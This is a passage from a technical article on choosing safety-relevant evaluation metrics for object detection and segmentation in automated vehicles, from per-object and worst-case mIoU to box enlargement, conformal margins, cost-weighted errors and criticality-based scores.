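| 3 | One of 5,000 | Missed | 0% |
| 4 | One of 5,000 | Found | 100% |

The IoU pooled over the four images is 185,000 / 195,000, or 94.9%. The mean over images is 73.7%. The mean over pedestrians is 60%, which matches the share of pedestrians the model found, three out of five.

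Real differences in size are larger than in this example. Wang and colleagues show a picture from Mapillary Vistas, another street-scene collection, in which the front wheel of one car takes up about 600,000 pixels. In a second picture, an entire car takes up about 1,000. The pooled score counts as many missed pixels for 600 such distant cars as for that one wheel.

Wang and colleagues propose three finer scores to report alongside the pooled one. All begin with separate counts for each image or object:

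- **Per-image mIoU** averages the IoUs of the classes in each image, then averages over the images.
- **Per-class mIoU** averages the image-level IoUs of each class over the images that contain it, then averages over the classes.
- **Per-object mIoU** averages the IoUs of the individual objects in each class, then averages over the classes.

The order of averaging matters when a class is rare. In the paper's example with five images and three classes, one class appears in only one image, alongside one other class. It has a tenth of the weight in the per-image score but a third in the per-class score. The two scores are 71.2% and 72.4%, but the gap could be much wider if the model did badly on the rare class.

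Per-object scores need labels that separate the objects and a rule for assigning surplus pixels, which are those the model wrongly marks as the class. The found and missed pixels of each labelled pedestrian are easy to count, but a segmentation model doesn't separate one pedestrian from another, so its surplus pixels don't belong to any particular one. Wang and colleagues divide the surplus pixels among the objects of the class in proportion to their size, which they acknowledge is an approximation. If an image has pedestrians of 90,000 and 5,000 pixels, both fully found, and 9,500 surplus pixels, the large one is assigned 9,000 and the small one 500. Both then have an IoU of 90.9%, even if all the surplus pixels lie around the small one.

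Mun, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Small Objects Matters in Weakly-supervised Semantic Segmentation*, compute a similar per-object score differently. They split the predicted area into connected parts and assign each part to the objects it overlaps. They open with two predictions that have the same IoU, although one misses a whole object and the other has only minor errors. They also start from a perfect segmentation of the dogs in PASCAL VOC and delete one dog at a time, from smallest to largest. The pooled score hardly changes as the small dogs are removed and then falls quickly, whereas the per-object score declines steadily.

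### The worst images

An average over images can still hide a few complete failures. Wang and colleagues therefore add worst-case scores. For each class, they sort the images that contain it by IoU and average only the lowest q percent:

worst-q IoU = (1/m) × Σ IoU_i, summed over the m lowest-scoring images, with m = max(1, ⌊n × q / 100⌋)

Here n is the number of images that contain the class. They use q = 1 and q = 5 for extremely hard cases. For a broader score, they average the results for q = 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which gives the lowest-scoring images the most weight.

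The table shows results for DeepLabV3+, a widely used segmentation network, on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes. Its backbone, the part that extracts features from the image, is a ResNet-101.

| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 96.4% |
| Pooled mIoU | 80.9% |
| Per-image mIoU | 76.2% |
| Per-class mIoU | 70.2% |
| Per-object mIoU | 69.8% |
| Per-class mIoU, average of the ten worst-case levels | 52.6% |
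| Per-class mIoU, worst 5% | 17.1% |
| Per-class mIoU, worst 1% | 5.0% |

The model and the images are the same in every row. The results are starker on PASCAL Context, a collection of everyday photographs, where all 15 models in the study have a per-class mIoU between 46% and 60% but score 0% on the worst 1%.

Worst-case scores depend on few images. If a class appears in 90 images, the worst 5% is four images and the worst 1% is one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend q = 5 or more for small datasets. Where the worst outcomes matter most, they recommend the average over ten levels.

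Averaging only the worst 5% of images also doesn't fully prevent easy images from diluting failures. Suppose a class appears in 100 images, five with an IoU of 0% and the rest with 90%. The worst-5% score is 0%. If the engineers add 900 easy images with an IoU of 90%, the worst 5% grows to 50 images and the score rises to 81%. A tester who compares sets of different sizes could average a fixed number of the worst images instead.

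### How much the choice changes the verdict

Wang and colleagues tested the scores on 12 datasets and 15 models, which combine six network designs with various backbones. Five datasets show street scenes, two of them at night, four contain everyday pictures and three contain satellite images. They trained the models themselves, three times each, using the same recipe, and reused the models trained on Cityscapes for the two night-time datasets. The work took about a year of computing time on one A100 processor.

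Averaged over ten datasets, excluding the night-time sets, the models ranked in the same order by per-class and per-image mIoU, and in only a slightly different order by pooled mIoU. The largest exception was UNet, an older design popular in medicine, which dropped further when only the worst 5% of images counted. No model was best on every metric and dataset. UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone usually led, but two models with an MiT-B4 backbone beat it on many worst-case scores.

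Single classes showed larger differences. For trucks in Cityscapes, the results were:

| | Pooled IoU for trucks | Mean IoU over images with trucks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | 81.5% | 53.9% |
| UNet | 65.6% | 53.0% |

UNet processes a smaller area around each pixel, so it performs poorly on trucks that fill much of the picture but recognises small ones well. Wang and colleagues present the example as evidence that the finer scores are less biased towards large objects. The example also shows a drawback for safety testing, because a truck that fills the picture is close to the car, and UNet's weakness on such trucks barely shows in the finer score. Giving every image or object equal weight removes the bias towards size, but it doesn't measure danger, which depends on where the object is and what the car is about to do.

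The pooled score can also hide progress. When Wang and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes with the standard cross-entropy loss, it scored 80.7% on pooled mIoU and 67.6% on per-class mIoU. Adding a loss aimed at per-class mIoU raised the per-class score to 70.5% but changed the pooled score by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

Mun and colleagues found larger changes in rankings among models trained with weak labels, such as the names of the objects in an image, instead of a label for every pixel. On PASCAL VOC, the rank correlation between pooled mIoU and their per-object score was 0.79. It fell to 0.38 on a set of 1,137 images they assembled to have similar numbers of small, medium and large objects. The model with the highest pooled mIoU on PASCAL VOC, 72.7%, scored only 14.7% on objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, while another model with a pooled mIoU of 70.4% scored 23.2%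 on them. Weak labels may make small objects especially hard to learn, so this result is compatible with the stable rankings of Wang and colleagues. But it suggests that two metrics can look more interchangeable than they are when a dataset has few small objects.

Both studies mostly rank models, whereas a fitness function ranks images or batches for one fixed model. Two metrics that rank the same model first out of 15 can still rank different batches as the hardest of 15. In the four-image example, adding ten missed pedestrians of 5,000 pixels each lowers the pooled IoU from 94.9% to 75.5%, and the mean over pedestrians from 60% to 20%.

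Image-level scores let engineers look at the failures directly. All 15 models scored worst on one of the same two Cityscapes images. Images on which many models score poorly can be valuable tests, but Wang and colleagues warn that they can also be labelling errors. In COCO-Stuff, a large set of everyday pictures, most models had an IoU of 0 on some mislabelled images. Engineers should therefore check the labels of low-scoring images before counting them as model failures.

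### Classes that are not in the image

If an image contains no pedestrians and the model marks none, the pedestrian IoU is undefined (0 / 0). If the model marks some, the IoU is 0, but evaluators can choose whether to count it. With several classes, Wang and colleagues leave out every class that is absent from the ground truth, even if the model predicts it. An older definition by Csurka and colleagues gives such a class a score of 0.

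Suppose the model labels 5,000 of 400,000 road pixels as a pedestrian in an image with five classes and no pedestrian. The IoU for road is 98.75%. Under the rule of Wang and colleagues, the image has an mIoU of 99.75%, so the false pedestrian barely lowers the score. Under the older rule, pedestrian enters the mean as a sixth class with an IoU of 0, and mIoU falls to 83.1%.

Wang and colleagues defend their choice on safety grounds, because they consider missed objects more important than a few stray pixels of an absent class, which would otherwise lower the score as much as overlooking a car. For DeepLabV3+, per-class mIoU is 70.2% under their rule and 56.1% under the older one on Cityscapes, and 46.2% and 24.0% on Mapillary Vistas. Two teams that both report "per-class mIoU" can therefore differ by 20 points for this reason alone. For a single foreground class, such as road against everything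 else, Wang and colleagues do give a false detection a score of 0.

The pooled score counts these false positives because it adds up all pixels that the model assigns to a class, including those in images without that class. This may explain why pooled mIoU, which is normally higher than per-class mIoU, was lower (25.9% versus 33.2%) when the DeepLabV3+ models trained on Cityscapes processed the Nighttime Driving images. A tester who used only the per-class score would have seen a smaller drop from day to night.

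A few very large false regions can also sharply lower a pooled score by themselves. *FineRS* (2025), which works with small objects, reports gIoU and cIoU. These usually mean the average IoU over images and the pooled IoU. On the smallest objects, one model has a gIoU of 26.3% and a cIoU of 0.86%. A single bad image can produce such a gap. Suppose 100 images each contain a 100-pixel target, and a model outlines 99 targets perfectly but marks 1,000,000 pixels around the last one. The mean over images is 99%, and the pooled IoU is 1%.

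### Practice since 2023

Pooled mIoU has remained the standard since Wang and colleagues published their proposal in October 2023. *Excavating in the Wild* (2024), which presents a dataset for excavators and other off-road machines, accumulates IoU over the entire test set and acknowledges that the metric favours large areas. *Excite, Attend and Segment (EASe)* (2026) still calls mIoU the most popular metric for semantic segmentation. *A3-FPN* (2026) describes mIoU as robust even when the classes are very unevenly distributed. A rare class does have the same weight as a common one, but large objects still outweigh small ones within a class. The pedestrian example also shows that, with 19 classes, each class contributes only a nineteenth of the score.

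*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a large reliability benchmark, reports mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy, and finds them strongly correlated. Its worst-case score is the lowest mIoU across a range of image corruptions and attacks. If fog is the worst corruption, the score is the mIoU over all foggy images, so a single missed pedestrian can still have little effect on it.

### A box with a lower IoU can be safer

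Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, argue that in object detection a box with a higher IoU need not be safer. They compare four predictions for a pedestrian:

1. The box misses the pedestrian entirely, and IoU is 0.
2. The box covers most of the pedestrian but leaves a part outside, and IoU is above 0.5.
3. The box is much too large but contains the whole pedestrian, and IoU is below 0.5.
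4. The box fits perfectly, and IoU is 1.

Cheng and colleagues assume that the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path, never enters a predicted box, treats the area outside as free to drive in, and keeps no safety distance around the box. With such a planner, the car may hit the part of the pedestrian outside the box in the second case, but it can't hit the pedestrian in the third. Cheng and colleagues therefore define a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the labelled box.

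Suppose the pedestrian's box is 60 pixels wide and 150 high. A predicted box of 42 by 150 pixels inside it has an IoU of 0.70, and one of 100 by 200 pixels around it has an IoU of 0.45. At a threshold of 0.5, the narrow box counts as a true positive, and the wide box counts as a false positive plus a missed pedestrian. A search that maximises FNR would therefore keep the image with the wide box and discard the one with the narrow box, when for this planner it should do the reverse.

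The argument is weaker if the planner keeps a safety distance, because it can then tolerate a small part of the pedestrian falling outside the box. Oversized boxes also satisfy containment, as they do a very low IoU threshold, so a tester who uses containment needs a second measure to detect them.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* combines the two by accepting a detection only if its IoU passes a threshold and its intersection over area (IoA) is 1. IoA divides the shared area by the area of the true box alone. The paper's landing system crops the image to the predicted box and then looks for the runway's corners, and it can't reliably estimate the aircraft's position from fewer than three. The crop must therefore contain the whole runway, but the corners become imprecise if it is too large. Enlarging a box around its centre can never lower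 its IoA, but it can lower its IoU. In the pedestrian example, the narrow box has an IoA of 0.70 and the wide one an IoA of 1.

*EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) and later *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) use another variant, which keeps the form of IoU but gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the vehicle.

### Enlarging the boxes

Cheng and colleagues propose enlarging every predicted box before it reaches the planner. They measure how much each box in the training images would have to grow to contain its label, then take the largest factor for the width and for the height. In their example, the software makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

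They then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical deductions, to try to prove that the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrian in operation. At first, it seemed enough to assume that the training data faithfully represent the operational design domain and that the enlarged boxes cover all labels in the training data. The proof failed until they also assumed that every label contains its pedestrian and added the rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. The assumption about the training data is very strong because, in the form they used, it requires the model to behave in operation exactly as it did on the training images.

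Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, replace the measured factor with a worst case. If a predicted box has an IoU of at least α with the true box, then multiplying its width and height by

k = (2 − α) / α

always makes it large enough. The hardest case is a predicted box of the right height that covers only a strip at one edge of the object. Let the object have width l, so that the strip has width αl. Enlargement keeps the centre fixed, so half the width must grow from αl / 2 to αl / 2 + (1 − α)l to reach the far edge. The ratio of the new half-width to the old one is (2 − α) / α. Schuster and colleagues prove that no other arrangement needs a larger factor.

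At an IoU of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the box grows to nine times its area. They compared this bound with the factors that a small YOLOv5 detector needed for the width of cars in images from a driving simulator:

| Minimum IoU | Worst-case factor | Largest measured factor | Mean measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

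Most boxes needed almost no enlargement, but a few needed a great deal, and a mean IoU or mean enlargement factor would hide those few. The calculation also gives IoU a definite safety meaning if every detection must meet a minimum value. If the system enlarges boxes by a factor k of 1.5, any box with an IoU of at least 2 / (1 + k), or 0.8, will cover its object once enlarged.

The planner's safety distance can replace some of the enlargement. Schuster and colleagues subtract 2X / W from the enlargement factor, where X is the distance kept on each side and W is the largest width at which the object can appear. The longest car German traffic law allows, seen along its diagonal, is 7.43 metres wide. A distance of 50 centimetres lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87. If IoU is always at least 0.9, a distance of 82 centimetres makes enlargement unnecessary.

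Enlarging the boxes also makes the usual scores misleading. A perfect box enlarged by a factor of 1.9 in width and 1.2 in height has an IoU of 0.44 with the pedestrian, so a test at a threshold of 0.5 would record a miss. Engineers have to measure IoU before the enlargement, or check that the enlarged boxes contain the pedestrian.

Newer methods set the margin with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a separate calibration set. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, describe the basic rule. For each of n calibration examples, let the loss be 1 if the enlarged box fails to contain the object and 0 otherwise. The software picks the smallest margin for which

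(sum of the losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is now the tolerated share of failures. With 999 examples and a tolerance of 10%, the margin may leave at most 99 objects uncovered. The expected failure rate on a new example is then at most 10%, whatever the model. In *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which applies the technique to railway signals, the engineers can instead require that the enlarged boxes cover a set share of the target's pixels on average.

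*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports that only 10.6% of the detected signals lay entirely inside their predicted boxes before the boxes were enlarged. With margins set for a target of 90%, the share was 92.1% when the software added a fixed number of pixels and 89.4% when it scaled the margins with the size of the box. A yes-or-no test of containment would thus have counted almost nine in ten original detections as failures, including boxes that were a pixel too small. Either IoA or the enlargement that a box needs distinguishes these from serious errors, which gives a search more information to guide it.

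All these methods can correct only the boxes that the detector produces. If it misses a pedestrian, there is no box to enlarge, so testing the margins can't replace counting missed objects. The conformal guarantee also assumes that calibration and test images come from the same distribution. Images that a search selected because the model fails on them violate that assumption, and the failure rate on them may be far above 10%.

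A guarantee over all classes together can hide a weak class, just as a mean can. If 90% of the objects are cars and 10% are pedestrians, margins that cover 95% of the cars but only 45% of the pedestrians still reach 90% coverage overall. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) addresses this by splitting the calibration set by class and computing a separate margin for each class, which requires enough labelled pedestrians to calibrate on.

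## Choosing the metric by the harm an error can do

To choose a metric for a safety test, engineers trace each kind of error from the model's output to what the machine does next. In a car that brakes automatically for stop signs, if the model misses a sign, the car enters the junction without slowing down and may hit crossing traffic. This breaks the safety goal that the car stops at every stop sign, and the false negative rate (FNR) measures how often the model misses a sign. If the model reports a sign that doesn't exist, the car brakes on an open road and the driver behind may run into it. That breaks another goal, that the car never brakes hard without a reason, and engineers measure it by the number of false alarms per hour of driving.

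The same model may need a different metric in a different system. If the software only shows the sign on the dashboard, the driver still has to stop the car, and the main danger may be that the driver learns to ignore the display after frequent false alarms. In aircraft wing inspection, a missed bracket may end up in service, whereas a false alarm only leads to a second look.

FNR is the natural starting point for systems that avoid collisions, because later software can rarely correct a miss. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* notes that a planner can't reliably avoid obstacles that the detector missed or misplaced unless it drives very cautiously everywhere.

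### From a hazard to a target value

A target value should refer to the harmful event, which is rarely an error in a single image. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 32 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds another 4. Missing the sign at 80 metres does no harm if the model finds it before the car is 36 metres away. Liao and colleagues note that a detector may miss an object in one of several consecutive images as long as the tracker, the software that follows objects over time, still keeps a record of it.

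Suppose the car records five images of the sign before it has to brake, and one detection is enough. The model misses 20% of signs in single images. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a sign in all five images would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all have the same cause, such as snow on the sign, the model fails on all five and the probability stays at 20%. The single-image FNR doesn't show which case applies, so engineers should measure the share of signs that the car hasn't detected by the braking point and set the target for that share.

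A low false-alarm rate per image can still mean many false alarms per hour. The stop-sign model raises a false alarm on 0.2% of images without a sign, but a camera that takes ten images a second records 36,000 an hour, so the model would raise about 70 false alarms an hour. Making the car wait for several detections in a row before braking would remove isolated false alarms, but it would also delay the response to real signs.

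*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for pedestrians. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so both missed braking and needless braking are errors. The requirements for its detector include an FNR of at most 7% within 50 metres and false positives on at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres. They also limit how often the detector may miss the same pedestrian in consecutive images. At ten images a second, a 0.1% rate would still mean 36 false positives an hour, so a requirement for single images isn't enough to limit needless braking. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes how to derive safety requirements but leaves the target values to the developers.

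### The harm from false alarms

A model that predicts a sign in every image has a perfect FNR. Liao and colleagues describe a similar loophole in their safety requirement. A detector could satisfy it by placing every predicted box directly in front of the car, but the car would then be unable to move.

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) treats missed objects mainly as a threat to safety and false alarms as a threat to reliability. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences, so it depends mainly on detecting dangerous objects. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, which a false alarm interrupts when it makes the car brake unnecessarily. The division is useful, but it can make false alarms look harmless. Sudden braking on a motorway can also injure people, so a hazard analysis should count false alarms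 that cause it as a safety matter wherever other vehicles follow closely.

Regulators test for both errors. The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, requires a car to stop without hitting a test vehicle or a pedestrian dummy. As issued in 2024, it also has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add 0.25 g or more of braking (about 2.5 m/s²) in either test. These tests cover only two situations, and a car that brakes for red advertisements could pass both. Engineers therefore need to set their own limit on false alarms and test it with their own images.

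### Expected cost and F-beta

Expected cost combines both errors into one number. The engineers assign a cost to each miss, c_FN, and to each false alarm, c_FP:

cost = c_FN × FN + c_FP × FP

Suppose a miss is judged to be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The stop-sign model, with 40 misses and 20 false alarms, then has a weighted error score of 100 × 40 + 20, or 4,020. With a lower confidence threshold, it might miss only 10 signs but raise 400 false alarms, for a score of 1,400.

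| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | 40 | 10 |
| **False alarms** | 20 | 400 |
| **Accuracy** | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| **Precision** | 88.9% | 32.2% |
| **FNR** | 20% | 5% |
| **Expected cost** | 4,020 | 1,400 |

The lower threshold cuts the total harm by about two thirds, although accuracy and precision both fall. Engineers can often choose a threshold without knowing whether a miss is 60 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Here, the lower threshold avoids 30 misses and adds 380 false alarms, so it does less harm as long as a miss is more than 380 / 30, or about 12.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

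The share of images with a sign matters as well. With π for that share and F for the false alarm rate, the mean cost per image is:

cost per image = c_FN × π × FNR + c_FP × (1 − π) × F

When 2% of images show a sign, as in the test set, the expected harm per image is 0.40 at the current threshold and 0.14 at the lower one. If only one image in a thousand shows a sign, the figures are 0.022 and 0.046, so the current threshold is less harmful. A test set collected for its difficulty usually contains far more signs than an ordinary drive, so engineers should measure FNR and F on the test images but estimate π, the share of images that show a sign, from ordinary driving.

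In theory, the cost ratio also determines the best threshold. If the model's confidence p were the true probability of a sign, reporting the sign would lower the expected cost whenever p × c_FN exceeds (1 − p) × c_FP. With a ratio of 100, that means any confidence above 1/101, or about 1%. Neural networks' confidence scores often don't match real probabilities, so in practice engineers compare several thresholds on a validation set.

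Cost works well as a fitness function because it is defined for every image, including those without a sign. Batch A, where the model misses 50 of the 100 snowy signs, has a cost of 5,000. Batch B, where it raises 50 false alarms on the 100 streets, has a cost of 50. Both batches still show up as failures, and the more harmful one has the higher cost.

F-beta is a more familiar way of giving misses extra weight. It combines precision and recall, and in terms of counts it is:

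F_β = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

In the denominator of the Fβ score, a miss counts β² times as much as a false alarm. The F2 score, which *RipBench* uses to favour recall, therefore counts a miss as four false alarms. Counting a miss as 100 false alarms requires a β of 10.

| | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **F1** | 84.2% | 48.1% |
| **F2** | 81.6% | 68.3% |
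| **F10** | 80.1% | 93.2% |

The current threshold still scores better under F2. A team that chose F2 because "recall matters more" would therefore keep a threshold that, by the team's own estimate, does almost three times as much harm as the alternative.

F-beta also has a flaw as a fitness function for separate batches. Batch B contains no signs, so TP is zero and F-beta is 0% whether the model raises one false alarm or 100. Batch A has an F10 of 50.2%, and its F-beta is above zero at every value of β. Batch B would therefore always look harder than batch A, even though the engineers gave misses more weight to make batch A look harder.

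### Weighting each object by its danger

Expected cost as defined so far treats all misses alike. Suppose a scene contains one pedestrian just in front of the car and nine far away on the pavement. Missing any one of them gives an FNR of 10%. To separate the cases, a tester can give each pedestrian a weight for criticality, which is how dangerous it would be to miss that person in that scene:

weighted recall = sum of the weights of found objects / sum of all weights

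If the near pedestrian has a weight of 1.0 and each of the nine distant ones has a weight of 0.1, the weights add up to 1.9. Weighted recall is 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, if the model misses only the near pedestrian, and 1.8 / 1.9, or 95%, if it misses only one distant pedestrian.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi derive the weights from three quantities: the object's present distance, how close it will come to the car if both keep their velocity, and how long it will take to get there. The user sets a limit Z for each quantity. A value x scores

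κ = max(0, 1 − x² / Z²)

and the three scores combine into one weight:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_distance)(1 − κ_closest approach)(1 − κ_time)

In this example, the limits are 30 metres for an object's current distance, 20 metres for its closest passing distance and 8 seconds for the time until it passes. A car 15 metres away that will pass within 5 metres in 2 seconds has a weight of 0.999. A car 27 metres away that will pass at 18 metres in 7 seconds still has a weight of 0.50, although none of its three scores exceeds 0.24. The formula also gives full weight to any object with one perfect score, so a car straight ahead that the vehicle is approaching at walking pace counts as much as one it is about to hit.

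Safety-weighted recall divides the total weight of the objects the detector found by the total weight of all real objects. The weights in the denominator are calculated from true positions and speeds, but those in the numerator come from the detector's estimates, so an overestimate can hide a missed object. If two cars each have a true weight of 0.5, and the detector misses one but overestimates the weight of the other as 1.0, the score is 1.0 / 1.0, or 100%. A tester who wants to find misses should use the true weights in both places. Reliability-weighted precision applies the same idea to false alarms, so a falsely detected car in the vehicle's path counts more than one far to the side.

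One study compared nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, under 1,500 combinations of three limits. The nuScenes benchmark counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the real object's centre. When the maximum distance between centres was 0.5 metres, the ranking by weighted average precision differed from the usual ranking in 567 combinations. When it was 4 metres, the rankings differed in 1,425.

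The weights mostly reordered detectors whose scores were nearly equal. In one combination at the 0.5-metre limit, the detector with the best ordinary average precision (72.2%, against 71.7% for the runner-up) scored 0.08 percentage points below the runner-up once the weights were applied. The two weakest detectors kept their places in every combination at that limit.

### Adding the severity of a collision

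An object's criticality also depends on what a collision would do to it. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, a paper first presented in 2020, predict the positions of all road users for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. A missed object is critical if it comes closer than the safety distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. The metric then estimates the impact speed and assigns a factor that also depends on the type of road user:

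| Likely result of a collision | Factor |
|---|---|
| Almost no effect | 0.9 |
| Minor injuries | 0.75 |
| Serious injuries | 0.5 |
| High probability of death | 0 |

The metric multiplies a base score for detection quality by the lowest factor in the image. It also penalises late detections and requires tighter boxes for nearby objects. In one street scene, a detector finds five of nine objects without a false alarm, so precision is 100% and recall is 55.6%. The safety score is 0 because one of the missed objects is a cyclist on a collision course.

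Volk and colleagues tested three image detectors on the KITTI recordings and in simulated scenes:

| | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KITTI, recall** | 60% | 73% | 73% |
| **KITTI, safety score** | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| **Motorway, recall** | 23% | 10% | 4% |
| **Motorway, safety score** | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| **Country road, recall** | 60% | 36% | 14% |
| **Country road, safety score** | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

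On the simulated motorway, RRC found the fewest objects but had the highest safety score because it found more of the relevant ones. On the country road it scored 0.79, which is in the band labelled "very good", despite a recall of 14%. That scene had only two other road users, and the metric excluded one of them as too distant to be relevant. The result depends entirely on whether that exclusion was correct, so a tester should report recall alongside such a score.

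EPSM, the metric by Gamerdinger and colleagues, multiplies criticality by severity. For vehicles, one part of the criticality comes from the time to collision (TTC), the time until the two would meet:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This score is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at two and a half, and 0.01 at four. Two other scores cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and only the highest of the three is used. A pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres always has a criticality of 1, because people can change direction instantly.

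The severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For a 40-year-old pedestrian hit by a car at 50 km/h, the paper's model gives a probability of about 80% for death or serious injury and 5% for death. At 30 km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is 34%. The formula requires the pedestrian's age, which a tester would normally have to assume.

The object safety score counts the worst miss in a scene 16 times and the second-worst four times, so that many easy detections can't outweigh one deadly miss. On 4,995 images from 159 simulated accidents, recall averaged 95.0% and F1 97.4%, whereas the object safety score averaged 0.70 and fell as low as 0.02. In one sequence, a car approaches from the left and the detector never finds it. The object safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 images, while F1 stays between 76% and 93%.

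These results confirm that the formula responds to dangerous misses as intended, but they don't show that it predicts collisions, because every scenario contained a collision and a statistical sensor model replaced a real detector.

Researchers disagree about whether to weight errors by severity. Liao and colleagues argue that an automated car should avoid hitting anything, so no class of object should count more than another, although they allow that a developer could add such weights. A missed lorry can also kill the car's own passengers. But when a test budget covers only some of the failures, it is hard to ignore the difference between a damaged bumper and a cyclist's death.

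### Measuring the braking an error calls for

Weights between 0 and 1 have no physical meaning, which makes it hard to say what score is acceptable. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, express errors in units of speed and braking instead. For an object at distance R that moves at constant speed, the car has to brake at

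a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car approaches the object and t the reaction time. The formula follows from requiring that the car match the object's speed just before reaching it. For misses, the full method also allows for an object that speeds up or slows down.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 3.2 m/s² to avoid hitting a stationary car 40 metres away. If the detector doesn't find the stationary car until it is 20 metres away, the required deceleration is 7.3 m/s², which is an emergency stop. For a miss, the metric takes the highest required deceleration while the object goes undetected. Kaul and colleagues call a miss critical if this value is at least 4 m/s².

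For a false alarm, the metric calculates the loss of speed by multiplying the average braking by its duration. A car travelling at 15 m/s loses about 3.2 m/s if it brakes for one second for a phantom object 40 metres away. The threshold for a critical false alarm is 2.5 m/s, and the paper cites a limit of about 3.5 m/s from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. In one recording, a detector reported a phantom object about 25 metres ahead for 19 seconds. The required braking never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the total loss of speed was 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

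They applied both measures to three detection systems. For cars in nuScenes, the results were:

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phantom cars** | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| **Total loss of speed, m/s** | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| **Missed cars** | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| **Critical misses** | 696 | 764 | 919 |

CenterPoint detects more phantom objects than AB3DMOT but causes less needless braking, because its phantoms disappear sooner. BEVFusion is by far the best on false alarms but the worst on misses, so a team more concerned about missed cars would choose a different system from a team more concerned about phantom braking. The comparison uses the same confidence threshold for all three systems, and Kaul and colleagues caution that this gives each system a different balance of misses and false alarms.

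Across both datasets in the study, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the critical thresholds. Many of the remaining errors were also harmless. In nuScenes, about 90% of the critical missed cars were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The values in physical units can't always be taken literally either. The largest loss of speed in the study is 200 m/s, more than any road car could lose, because the formula keeps adding braking that the recorded car never performed. Kaul and colleagues recommend the measures for finding candidate failures, which is how a fitness function would use them, but not for certification.

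A car can also avoid a collision by steering, so the paper adds the sideways acceleration needed to steer around the object. In one scene, a detector misses a car in the same lane for 38 images. The required braking reaches the cap of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² would also avoid the collision if the next lane were free.

### Asking the planner

A more direct approach is to run the car's planner twice, once with the detected objects and once with the real ones, and compare the two paths. An error that leaves the path unchanged does not affect the score. Kaul and colleagues describe an earlier metric of this type, PKL, which measures how far the two paths diverge.

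The planner determines which objects matter, so the tester doesn't have to guess. But the result holds only for that planner, and a software update could change which images count as failures. A bad planner could also hide the detector's errors. If it ignores a pedestrian whether or not the detector finds one, the two paths are identical and the miss doesn't affect the score. Kaul and colleagues also object that a divergence between paths doesn't translate into a physical quantity for each error.

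### Evidence from simulated collisions

The best evidence for a safety metric would be that detectors with better scores cause fewer collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports a comparison of scores and collisions for Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC), a measure based on Liao and colleagues' requirement that a predicted box cover the whole object as seen from the car and be no farther away than the object. Both conditions are necessary because a large enough box can cover the object in the image even when it is too far away.

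The USC score is the share of the object that the predicted box covers, multiplied by the ratio of true to predicted distance, which can't exceed 1. If the box covers 90% of a car but places it at 22 metres instead of 20, the score is about 0.9 × 20/22, or 0.82. In the paper, the ratio is an average over the nearest point and the two visible outer corners.

In an earlier study, the same research group ran detectors in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car acts on the detections and the scene changes in response. The 2026 paper restates the correlation between each metric and the collision rate:

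| Metric | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| nuScenes detection score (NDS) | 0.806 |
| Mean USC | 0.814 |
| Average of NDS and mean USC | 0.925 |

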